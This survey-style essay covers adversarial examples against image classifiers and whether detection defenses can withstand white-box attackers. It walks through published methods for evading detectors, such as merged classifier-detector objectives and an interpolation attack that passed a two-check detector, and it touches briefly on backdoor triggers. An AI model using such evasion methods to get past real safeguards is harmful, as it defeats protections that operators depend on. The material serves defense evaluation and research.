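# What detection-based defenses can promise against white-box adversarial attacks

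## Adversarial attacks, detectors and the question of what to promise

Adversarial machine learning is the field of computer security that studies attacks on systems that learn from data, and defenses against those attacks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date its first papers to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a filter while keeping it readable. This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained system without changing the system itself. (Poisoning attacks, which alter the training data, raise separate problems.) Detection-based defenses against evasion try to spot altered inputs and reject them. An attacker who knows how such a defense works can try to design around it, and researchers have disagreed since 2017 about how well a defense must do against such an attacker to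 be worth having.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories. In MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as 784 numbers, and the categories are the digits from 0 to 9. The classifier computes a score for each digit and returns the digit with the highest score. This divides the space of all possible images into ten regions, with decision boundaries where two digits tie for the highest score. Training adjusts the classifier on labelled examples, and it can then be very accurate on new examples of the same kind. Carlini and Wagner (2017) report 99.4 percent accuracy for their MNIST network in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. That accuracy applies to typical images and is of little use for predicting how the network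 will perform on images that somebody has chosen to make it fail.

An adversarial example is an input of that second sort. The attacker usually starts from an ordinary input that the classifier labels correctly and moves it just across a decision boundary. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that hardly perceptible changes could make deep networks misclassify images. They computed the changes by maximizing the network's prediction error, and the same change could also fool a different network trained on different data.

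The standard illustration of an adversarial attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). For each pixel value in a photograph of a panda, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the error of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. They then moved every value in that direction by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The altered picture looks the same as the original to a human. GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence and the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3 percent, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images.

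Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why such a small change matters. If the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight, and the weights have average size m, the score shifts by ε × m × n. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the shift is 7, although no single input has moved noticeably. They hypothesize that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

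Adversarial attacks remain a problem. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) shows an image that a model describes as "a military tank" before an invisible alteration and "an ambulance" after it. An adversarial example is defined by the attacker's intention to cause a mistake. The alteration is often invisible but doesn't have to be, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that this is frequently misunderstood.

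### Measuring the strength of an attack

Attack strength is the size of the change to the input, and most papers measure it with one of two distances. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, max |zᵢ|, where zᵢ is the change to value i. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, √(Σ zᵢ²).

The L∞ and L2 distances can give very different measures of the same change. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. If an attacker shifts every value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the L∞ distance is 0.01 and the L2 distance is about 0.55. If the attacker instead shifts only one value by 0.55, the L2 distance is about the same, but the L∞ distance is 55 times larger. Both distances are stand-ins for what a person would notice, which nobody knows how to express as a formula.

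A claim about an attack or a defense therefore needs to specify a distance measure and a limit. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting performance over a range of limits, since a classifier that does better on clean data may get worse faster as attacks grow. A larger limit generally helps the attacker, though not equally against every model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* reports that attacks meant to force a particular wrong answer succeeded more than 45 percent of the time on one model at the larger limits, and about 2 percent of the time on another at every limit.

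### How a detector works

A detector gives each input a score, which should be high for manipulated inputs and low for ordinary ones. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the input. Otherwise, it keeps the classifier's label.

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes a detector that runs the classifier on the image as received and on a coarsened copy, with fewer colour levels or with neighbouring pixels smoothed together. On an ordinary photograph the two predictions nearly agree, because coarsening removes little that matters. On an adversarial example, coarsening tends to remove the fine adjustments the attack depends on, so the predictions diverge. The detector flags an image when the difference between the predictions exceeds a threshold, which Xu, Evans and Qi set so that about 5 percent of legitimate images exceed it. Against eleven attacks, none of which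 took the detector into account, a version that combines several kinds of coarsening caught 98 percent of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85 percent on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of colour photographs.

Some other detectors take their score from a second network trained to tell attacked inputs from clean ones. Others model the activity that clean inputs produce in the classifier's inner layers, and score a new input by how unusual its activity is.

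The 98 and 85 percent figures are true positive rates, the share of attacks that the detector flags. The 5 percent is a false positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs that it flags by mistake. Both rates depend on the same threshold, so lowering it catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate inputs. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Researchers often summarize it by the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random legitimate input. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

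A true positive rate means little without the false positive rate and the name of the attack. Carlini and Wagner tried two detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that catching 70 percent of attacks meant rejecting 40 percent of legitimate images. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports that one older detector, which it compares with its own method, caught 92.3 percent of the examples from one attack and 16.8 percent from another. The area under the curve averages over thresholds that no operator would use, so *NeuroTrace* (2026), which presents a more recent detector, also gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

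### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a false positive rate of 1 percent can be far too high when attacks are rare. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack and that a detector with this rate catches 90 percent of attacks. In a million inputs, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate inputs, which is about 111 false alarms for each attack caught.

Catching more attacks barely reduces the number of false alarms per detected attack. Even a detector that caught every attack would raise 100 false alarms for each one. To get one false alarm per detected attack, the defender would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.009 percent, or less than one legitimate input in 11,000. Feature squeezing, with a detection rate of 85 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, would raise 588 false alarms per detected attack.

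Security engineers know this as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) says the field still has no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate must be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports the problem in practice with a detector of malicious computer commands. The detector produced far more false positives than expected, and raising the alarm threshold risked missing real attacks.

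The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If one input in 100 is an attack, the same detector produces only 1.1 false alarms per attack caught. Attacks could be that common on a service where an attacker sends many trial inputs in search of one that works. The consequences of a false alarm also vary. Repeating a medical scan is a nuisance, while stopping a car on a motorway may be dangerous.

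### Rejecting an input or labelling it correctly

Robust classification aims to label an attacked input correctly rather than flag it, so a tampered "5" should still be classified as a "5". One common method is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. Carlini and Wagner write that researchers turned to detection after most attempts at robust classification had failed.

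Unlike a robust classifier, which returns only a label, a detector gives the operator a warning to act on. Xu and colleagues suggest, for example, that a drone could return to base. Even when nobody is attacking, robust training can lower accuracy on clean inputs, and a detector rejects some of them.

Either kind of defense may be proactive or reactive, but researchers use these words in two ways. For Biggio and Roli, designers build a reactive defense in response to past attacks and a proactive one by simulating future attacks before release. Their example of a reactive race is image spam. Around 2005, spammers began hiding their text inside images. Designers built filters that could read text in images, spammers added noise to the images, and designers then turned to visual features.

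In their survey of attacks and defenses, *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) use "proactive" more narrowly, for a defense set up without specific information about the attacker's strategy, aims or knowledge. A detector trained only on clean inputs qualifies. A detector trained on examples of particular attacks fits this definition badly, even if its designer simulated those attacks in advance, and Miller and colleagues note that one such detector did poorly against a strategy it had not been trained on. Under this definition, the defender first commits to a detector, and the attacker may then study it and design an attack specifically against it. Miller and colleagues call this a "reactive attack", but the usual name is now "adaptive attack".

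### What the attacker knows

How far an attacker can adapt depends on what they know. The literature uses three levels of attacker knowledge. All three assume that the attacker knows the classifier, but they differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector.

| Attacker | Knowledge of the detector | Name in Carlini and Wagner | Nearest name in Miller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector-unaware | None | Zero-knowledge | White box for the classifier, black box for the detector |
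| Limited-knowledge | Its type and how it was trained, but not its trained parameters | Limited-knowledge | Grey box |
| White-box | Everything, including the threshold | Perfect-knowledge | Fully white box |

Papers use the same names for different attackers. Carlini and Wagner's "zero-knowledge" attacker knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. Biggio and Roli use the same phrase for an attacker who does not know the classifier either and can at most query it. Carlini and Wagner apply "black box" to the limited-knowledge attack, whereas Miller and colleagues' attacker who is black box for the detector knows nothing about it. Cases within the table's first row can also differ, since an attacker who knows nothing about a detector may still suspect that one exists and keep the changes small as a precaution.

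A detector-unaware attacker optimizes against the classifier alone and gets past the detector only by luck. A limited-knowledge attacker can train a substitute detector on similar data, defeat it, and hope that the result transfers to the real one. A white-box attacker can optimize against the real detector directly. *USAD* (2026) formulates this attack as a single optimization over a batch of images, in which the attacker looks for the changes that maximize the classifier's error minus the detector's score, subject to an L∞ distance of at most ε for each image. Under this objective, a change that fools the classifier but raises the detector's score too far is worse than one that causes slightly less error and a lower score.

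*Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that detectors can look effective against attacks aimed only at the classifier but fail once the attacker's objective includes the detector's score. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also states how much the attacker knew.

### Three candidate yardsticks

Suppose, then, that an attacker knows the classifier, the detector and the threshold. What may a user reasonably expect of the detector?

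One possible promise is that a detector with a tolerable false positive rate will stop every attack, even from a fully informed adversary. Carlini and Wagner demanded something close to this in 2017. Miller and colleagues replied that such a detector may be impossible, and pointed to two quantities that a detector might improve without stopping every attack.

The effective success rate is the share of attempts that both fool the classifier and escape the detector. If 95 attempts in 100 fool the classifier and the detector flags 57 of those 95, the effective success rate is 38 percent. The work factor is the effort an attacker needs for one success, in computation, time, money or skill. A detector can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. A detector that stops nine attempts in ten sharply lowers the effective success rate, but the work factor stays trivial if each attempt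 takes almost no effort. A detector can also raise the computing time per attempt from a minute to a week without changing the effective success rate, if every attempt still succeeds.

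## The demand that a detector withstand an attacker who knows it

Near the end of their 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner advised anyone proposing a defense to show both that it catches adversarial examples and that an adversary who knows about it "can not generate attacks that evade detection". Two years later, Miller and colleagues objected to this sentence.

### The reasoning behind the demand

The demand assumes that attackers find out which defense they face. Carlini and Wagner include the informed attacker as one of three cases to test, but they do not argue for this assumption. How realistic that attacker is remains a separate dispute.

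An attacker who knows about a detector has good reason to adapt to it, because a rejected input achieves nothing. But adapting would not help if adversarial examples differed from ordinary images in some way that no attacker could remove, because a detector could look for that difference. Carlini and Wagner looked for such a difference by testing ten detectors from seven papers, and they report finding none.

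Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector relied on a seemingly fundamental difference between ordinary and adversarial images that an attacker can avoid. It uses principal component analysis, which represents each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much ordinary images vary along each one. On MNIST, adversarial digits contained far more of the last patterns than ordinary digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels. These are nearly always zero in ordinary MNIST images, because the digits are centered, but the usual attack algorithms change them slightly. An attacker can evade the detector by confining the changes to the earlier patterns. On CIFAR-10, there was no detectable difference even without that restriction.

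A detector's success rate against attackers unaware of it depends partly on traces specific to the algorithm that generated the adversarial examples. Metzen and colleagues trained a second network to detect adversarial examples from the activity in the classifier's inner layers. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99 percent of the examples from two simple attacks. When Carlini and Wagner used their own stronger algorithm, still aimed only at the classifier, the best version of the detector they could train caught 81 percent and flagged 28 percent of legitimate images. They judged six of the ten detectors they examined to be much less effective than believed, even against attacks that weren't adapted to them.

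### A test or a pass mark

The demand may mean that designers must attack their own detector with full knowledge of it and publish the result, or that the detector must survive the attack. Designers who published that their detector stopped 60 percent of fully informed attacks would meet the first requirement but not the second.

Carlini and Wagner support both the view that a detector must withstand white-box attacks and the view that it need only be tested against them. The title of their recommendation, "Demonstrate white-box attacks fail", requires the defense to succeed. Their introduction asks only that a defense worth considering go through the same evaluation they used "as a first step towards arguing robustness".

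The pass mark is hard to apply as written because experiments can show only that particular attacks failed, not that every attack would. It also sets no limit on attack strength, and without one no detector could pass, since the attacker could replace a photograph of a truck with an unaltered photograph of an airplane. In their experiments, Carlini and Wagner let the attack search for the smallest change that works, report its average size, and judge by eye whether a person would notice it. When they call a detector defeated, they usually mean that the successful attack images still look like the originals.

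### One objective for the classifier and the detector

Their attacks build on an algorithm that they had published earlier for classifiers without a detector. Starting from an image x, it looks for an altered image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 distance between the two images. The second is a penalty that stays positive while some other label scores higher than the one the attacker wants. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too small, the image barely changes and the label stays correct, and if c is too large, the label changes but the image changes too much. The algorithm tries different values of c until it finds a good one. It lowers the total by gradient descent, repeatedly calculating how each pixel affects the total and adjusting all the pixels slightly.

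To defeat a detector as well, Carlini and Wagner merge the two systems into one. They take a classifier with N labels and add a further label, "adversarial", with the score

(D + 1) × (the classifier's highest score)

where D is the detector's output, positive when it flags the image. Suppose that the highest score for any digit is 8. If D is 0.5, the "adversarial" label scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.5, it scores 4 and loses. An image that the merged system labels as the attacker's chosen digit has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, and the original algorithm can search for one without further changes. The formula looks odd because the scores have to stay on a similar scale. If the detector's part varied by several orders of magnitude, no value of c would suit the whole search.

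Grosse and colleagues trained the classifier itself with an extra label for adversarial examples, so the attack can run on their network without merging in a separate detector.

Carlini and Wagner needed a different attack for the kernel density detector by Feinman and colleagues. The detector compares an image's activity in the last hidden layer with that of training images with the same label, and flags the image if the resemblance is too weak. Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector would usually catch. They then kept adjusting it, with an added penalty that disappears only once the image resembles its supposed class more closely than half of the training images do.

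### How much larger the changes had to be

The table gives the mean L2 distance between the original image and a successful adversarial example, first without the detector and then with it. The attacker has full knowledge of the detector.

| Detector | Dataset | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
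| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Kernel density (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Dropout randomization (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Dropout randomization (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 (implied) | 1.1 | about fivefold |

The attack succeeded every time against the detectors of Grosse and Gong, and 98 percent of the time against dropout randomization. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 distances come from different image sizes and classifiers, so only the increase within a row means much.

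Even the increases can mislead. Metzen's 34 percent sounds respectable, but if the attacker spread a distance of 0.227 evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value would move by only about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person could not see the change with the detector or without it. On MNIST, by contrast, 3.81 is about where Carlini and Wagner think people start to notice. (They call dropout's 3.68 the largest distortion that any of the defenses required, although their own figure for kernel density is higher.)

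A detector that works well on one dataset can fail on another. Kernel density was among the strongest detectors on MNIST but useless on CIFAR-10, where it scored 80 percent of adversarial images as more typical than the originals they came from.

Grosse and colleagues had claimed much more for their detector. The abstract of their 2017 paper, *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, states that the extra label either catches more than 80 percent of adversarial examples or increases the size of the change an attacker must make by more than 150 percent. On MNIST, that increase would have raised the mean distance from 2.05 to about 5.1. Carlini and Wagner measured 2.26, an increase of about 10 percent. On CIFAR-10, for which Grosse and colleagues had claimed nothing, Carlini and Wagner found an increase below 5 percent. The two results do not strictly contradict each other,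 because the abstract does not tie the 150 percent to any one of its several datasets and the attacks it names are simpler. The 10 percent is still the better guide to what the extra label does on MNIST, because it comes from an attack aimed at the defended network.

Several of the remaining methods failed for simpler reasons. Li and Li proposed a chain of detectors that accepts an image only if every detector accepts it. When Carlini and Wagner trained the chain against their algorithm, it rejected 92 percent of legitimate images on MNIST and 98 percent on CIFAR-10. Another method by Li and Li, which blurs each image before classifying it, removed 80 percent of barely misclassified examples from an attacker unaware of the blur. But the blur is a fixed calculation at the front of the network, so an attack that included it needed no larger changes to the images than before.

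A method by Bhagoji and colleagues shows why the choice of baseline matters. They discarded all but the first few principal components of each image before classifying it. Fooling the network with 25 components took changes nearly three times as large as fooling the same network with all 784. But an undefended convolutional network, the standard design for images, was both more accurate and harder to attack than the defended network.

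### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check, but an attack can fail either because no such image exists or because the search was poor. Dropout randomization, the detector that held up best in the 2017 study, nearly gained a much better reputation than it deserved.

Feinman and colleagues built a detector using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network. They ran the classifier many times on the same image, with different units off each time, and measured how much the predictions varied. Predictions should barely change for an ordinary image but vary more for an adversarial example, which depends on a delicate combination of units. With 30 runs per image, the detector caught 75 percent of attacks on MNIST and 95 percent on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it.

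Carlini and Wagner first attacked the detector with the merged system that had worked on other detectors. It still caught 60 percent of the adversarial examples. If the designers had run this experiment themselves, they could have reported in good faith that their detector stopped most attacks by an adversary with complete knowledge of it.

The algorithm could not find a workable value of c because the detector calculates its variation from the network's final probabilities, which can range over several orders of magnitude. Carlini and Wagner then removed the detector from the objective. They sampled a set of networks, each with a different fixed selection of units switched off, and looked for an image that all of them would give the same wrong label. If all the networks agree, the predictions do not vary, so the detector does not flag the image. This attack succeeded 98 percent of the time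 against the same detector.

Many defenses interfere with the search for adversarial examples, often unintentionally. Gradient descent relies on estimates of how a small change to each pixel would alter the result. If a defense rounds its inputs, adds random noise or contains sudden jumps, those estimates become useless or misleading and the search stalls, although adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this problem obfuscated gradients, after a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner.

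The standard remedy for a step such as rounding is to run the real defense forwards but calculate the gradient as if a smooth function replaced that step. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) shows how much this averaging can add to an attack. One defense, ME-Net, hides random parts of an image and reconstructs them before classification. Its designers had tested it using only the smooth substitute, and when Tramèr's team repeated that attack, the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35 percent. Averaging the gradient over 40 random masks reduced it to 15 percent.

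### Thirteen defenses whose designers had mostly run the test

By 2020, designers had largely accepted that they should attack their own defenses. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They wanted to know whether the tests were any good. They picked thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, most of them robust classifiers and a few of them detectors, and chose them for the variety of their ideas before knowing which would fall. Almost all of the papers included an adaptive attack. Tramèr's team circumvented every one of the thirteen, and the designers of twelve confirmed the results. (The other team did not reply.)

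Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defenses. The designers had often tested them with an adaptive attack borrowed from earlier work on a different defense, or with an objective that had too many parts for the search to satisfy them all. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues add that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defense that stops it, so surviving earlier adaptive attacks proves very little. They also argue that no automated tool can do this kind of evaluation. The best tool at the time had been tried on four of the same defenses and only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. It also could not be applied directly to many detectors.

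Detectors described as "circumvented" were weakened to very different degrees, and one by Yin and colleagues is at the milder end. They trained a separate detector for each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, using attacked images in training. When the classifier outputs a label, the detector for that label decides whether to accept the image. The designers' own attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the scores of all the detectors for wrong labels. Most of that effort was wasted, because only the detector for the predicted label affects the decision. Tramèr's team chose one wrong label at a time, raised only that label's detector score, and kept the best result across all the labels.

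With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of legitimate images, accuracy under attack fell from 30 percent to 11 percent. In a second version, in which the detectors also choose the label, it fell from 55 percent to 37 percent, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves without a detector. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will get the accuracy much lower, but concede that they cannot prove it. The detector fails to meet the pass mark but still stops some informed attacks. Although its designers had, in the reviewers' words, "seemed to have done everything right", their accuracy figures were far too high.

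### A detector built on a trade-off

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) accepts that an attacker can imitate any single property of ordinary images. It argues that an attacker who knows the detector should still struggle, because the detector requires two properties at once and imitating one makes it harder to imitate the other.

Adding a little random noise to every pixel of an ordinary photograph hardly changes the classifier's prediction, but a few steps of gradient descent are enough to push the photograph over a decision boundary. Both are possible because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a boundary can be very close in a few directions and far away in nearly all the others. Random noise almost never moves the image in one of those few directions, while gradient descent finds them quickly. The detector therefore adds noise to each image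 and measures how much the prediction changes. It also attacks the image and counts the steps until the label changes. If either number is too high, it flags the image.

An ordinary adversarial example lies just across a decision boundary, so noise easily moves it back, and the first check catches it. The attacker can push the image deeper into the wrong region to protect it from noise, but moving the image back out then takes more steps, which the second check should catch.

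Yu and colleagues tested this with an attack that had one goal for fooling the classifier and three for passing the checks. They tried two versions, each at three step sizes, with changes of up to 0.1 per value, which are often visible. The ImageNet results seem to support the trade-off. With thresholds that let each check flag 20 percent of legitimate images, the noise check caught 58.5 percent of one version's attacks at the smallest step size, and the step-count check caught 20.5 percent. At the largest step size, the noise check caught only 6.6 percent, but the step-count check caught 72.4 percent.

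Together, the checks caught at least 49 percent of attacks in all six settings at a false positive rate of 20 percent, and at least 26.4 percent at a rate of 10 percent. Flagging images at random would catch 20 and 10 percent, so the detector did better than chance against these attacks, whereas feature squeezing caught practically none of them. Checking one legitimate image took about five seconds. Yu and colleagues admit that the false positive rates are too high for most uses, and they wrote that the detector "raises the bar" for an attacker, not that it is impervious.

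Tramèr and colleagues suspected that an objective with four goals would be too hard to optimize. They also noticed that two standard versions of the attack, which normally perform within a few percentage points of each other, had reported success rates of 8.5 percent and 32 percent. They traced the gap to the published code. The usual algorithm moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction given by the gradient, but this code scaled the move by the size of the gradient. The gradient can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident, so the attack sometimes barely changed the image.

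They dropped the four goals and looked for a suitable image directly. They took 100 steps of the usual algorithm to make an adversarial example deep inside the wrong region, where it passes the noise check. Then they considered the straight line between that image and the original:

xₐ = a · x′ + (1 − a) · x

Here a is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the image is the original, and at a = 1 it is the deep adversarial example. Somewhere between the two there is often an image far enough inside the region to withstand noise and close enough to the boundary to cross it in a few steps. Trying 1,000 values of a took several minutes per image and sometimes missed the right one, because it could be smaller than 0.0001. A binary search was quicker. It moved the image closer to the boundary if it was too far away, moved it back if it was too near, and started again with a new example if the image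 failed both checks.

On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0 percent, and the detector caught none of the images. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy to below 1 percent, again with no detections, under the same limits Yu and colleagues had set on the attacker. The earlier worst case of 49 percent was the worst result from six settings of one attack.

For the algorithm that Yu's team ran, progress on one check did come at the expense of the other. This trade-off did not limit the attacker, because there were images that passed both checks. The detector used the same unusual code to count its steps, so the count was a poor measure of distance to the boundary. Yu and colleagues told Tramèr's team that they had intended this version. Tramèr and colleagues think the standard version would probably have made a better detector, and they leave readers to find out how much better.

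### The objections of Miller and colleagues

Miller and colleagues call the 2017 demand the "strong white box requirement" and complain that it comes without elaboration. They also point out that it omits false positives. This criticism of the wording is fair, since a detector that rejects every input would satisfy the demand. To fix this, they take the demand to mean a nearly perfect detection rate at an acceptably low false positive rate.

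Carlini and Wagner dealt with false positives in their next recommendation. They ask designers to report both true and false positive rates, to give the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and preferably to show the whole ROC curve. The omission appears only when one recommendation is read without the other. But Miller and colleagues are right in their other complaint, that the 2017 study does not report false positive rates consistently. For example, it reports that detectors by Grosse and Gong caught 98.5 and 98 percent of unaware attacks on MNIST, but not what share of legitimate digits they rejected.

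Miller and colleagues imagine someone defending the demand on the grounds that any successful attack might be catastrophic, so a detector must stop them all. They call this argument specious. Carlini and Wagner do not make it, and the demand for testing does not depend on it. Designers should attack their own detectors because weaker tests give wrong numbers, however much harm a successful attack would do. The pass mark, however, does need some argument of this kind. A detector that stops half of all informed attacks is plainly of some use where each success does limited harm, so anyone who would reject it has to explain why stopping half is worth nothing.

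Miller and colleagues also suspect that the pass mark is impossible to reach, because the attacker knows everything about the defense and the defender knows nothing about the attack. They do not prove this, but past results support them, since all ten detectors tested in 2017 and all thirteen defenses tested in 2020 fell short.

If they are right, the pass mark is useless for choosing between detectors, because all of them get the same result. The test is still worth running because it shows how much the defenses differ. Dropout randomization forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10, while the blur forced no increase. Carlini and Wagner grade their results this way, reporting that five of the ten defenses added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. They single out dropout as the only one they had not completely broken. Tramèr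 and colleagues likewise state that they were not trying to reduce every defense's accuracy to zero. The people who made the strict demand have mostly applied the looser one in their own work, and the evidence supports the looser one.

### Whether designers now run the test

The best recent count comes from the neighbouring field of backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with training so that the finished model misbehaves whenever an input contains a secret trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Some defenses inspect the training data, the model or each incoming input, so the same question arises of whether they can withstand an attacker who knows them. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers proposing backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025.

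An adaptive attacker was considered in some form for about 58 percent of the defenses, 67 percent at the security conferences and 55 percent at the AI conferences. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that designers "almost never" test against attackers who know the defense, but their own count contradicts this. The count is more trustworthy because they checked each paper and recorded the result.

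Eight years after the 2017 recommendations, about 77 of the 183 papers left out the most basic one. The share may be higher or lower for detectors of adversarial examples, where the demand originated. In that field, Tramèr and colleagues had already found in 2020 that nearly all papers followed it, though their sample was only thirteen. Designers have improved more clearly at releasing code, which was another of the recommendations. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten defenses because the designers would not release their code. About 80 percent of the backdoor papers come with code, so others can at least run the attack that the designers left out.

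The 58 percent is also generous, because it includes any paper that considered an adaptive attacker, however well it did so. Abad and colleagues caution that considering one does not by itself show that a defense works. The paper by Yu's team would have been included, even though its detector caught nothing once someone else designed the attack.

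## Whether detection is easier than robust classification

Showing that a detector fails usually requires designing an attack against it, and a failed attack does little to show that the detector is robust. Tramèr, who led the 2020 study of thirteen defenses, later found a way to question a detector's results without attacking it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, though an impractically slow one. If detectors were as good as the published figures suggested, many of them would therefore imply a breakthrough in robust classification that their designers had not claimed.

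### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system, which either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the unaltered image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. Its robust accuracy with detection is the share of images on which it is robust. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as a failure, so a system that rejects everything scores zero. To be robust on an image, a classifier that cannot reject must label every version within distance ε correctly.

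According to the theorem, a system that is robust on some share of images at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust on at least the same share at distance ε/2. The classifier runs the system on the input and outputs the system's label if there is one. If the system rejects the input, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and outputs that image's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

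To see why this works, suppose the system is robust at distance ε on an original image x, and let x̂ be an attacked version within ε/2 of x.

1. If the system accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ lies within ε of x and the system correctly labels everything it accepts there.
2. If the system rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty. The original x lies within ε/2 of x̂, and the system accepts it.
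3. The search may find some other accepted image x′ first. By the triangle inequality, its distance from x is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so the system's label for x′ is also right.

The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer valid message.

On clean images, the classifier is at least as accurate as the system, because it copies every label the system gives. Under attack, it fails on no more images than the system does. If the system wrongly rejects the clean original, step 2 no longer holds, and the classifier may make an error because the search finds nothing or finds an image with the wrong label.

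Most papers on detectors report separate error rates, so Tramèr adds them up:

share of failures ≤ false positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images

A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues flagged up to 20 percent of legitimate images and missed up to 19 percent of attacks, and the classifier behind it mislabelled 5 percent of clean images. These errors total at most 44 percent, so the system is robust on at least 56 percent of images. The true figure could be higher because the total may count some images twice.

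### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector labels the input, searches within ε/2 of it for an image with a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one. To evade the detector, an attacker needs an image x̂ within ε of the original whose whole ε/2-neighbourhood has the same wrong label. But the point halfway between x̂ and the original is within ε/2 of both, and the robust classifier labels it correctly, so the search finds a different label and the detector rejects x̂.

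At the same accuracy, a detector can therefore withstand changes to the input twice as large as a classifier can. If computing time is unlimited, detection has no further advantage.

The detector in this converse construction rejects legitimate users' clean images whenever they lie too close to a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean images drops to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

### What fourteen detectors implied

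Tramèr compares two hypothetical defenses for CIFAR-10. The first is a classifier with 90 percent robust accuracy against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, or four steps on the 8-bit scale. The second can reject inputs and has 90 percent robust accuracy at 8/255. Experts would have doubted the classifier at once, since the best one trained without outside data reached about 79 percent at 4/255. The detector is harder to judge because its task sounds easier but the changes are larger. By the theorem, if the detector exists, then a classifier with 90 percent robust accuracy at 4/255 also exists, so both claims deserve the same doubt.

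He then made this comparison for fourteen published detectors. For twelve of them, the published rates implied a classifier better than the best known at the time. The exceptions were detectors by Roth and by Jha. The table shows ten of the fourteen.

| Detector | Dataset and limit | Robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
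| ADA (Miller) | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Yin | CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feature squeezing (Xu) | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Grosse | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
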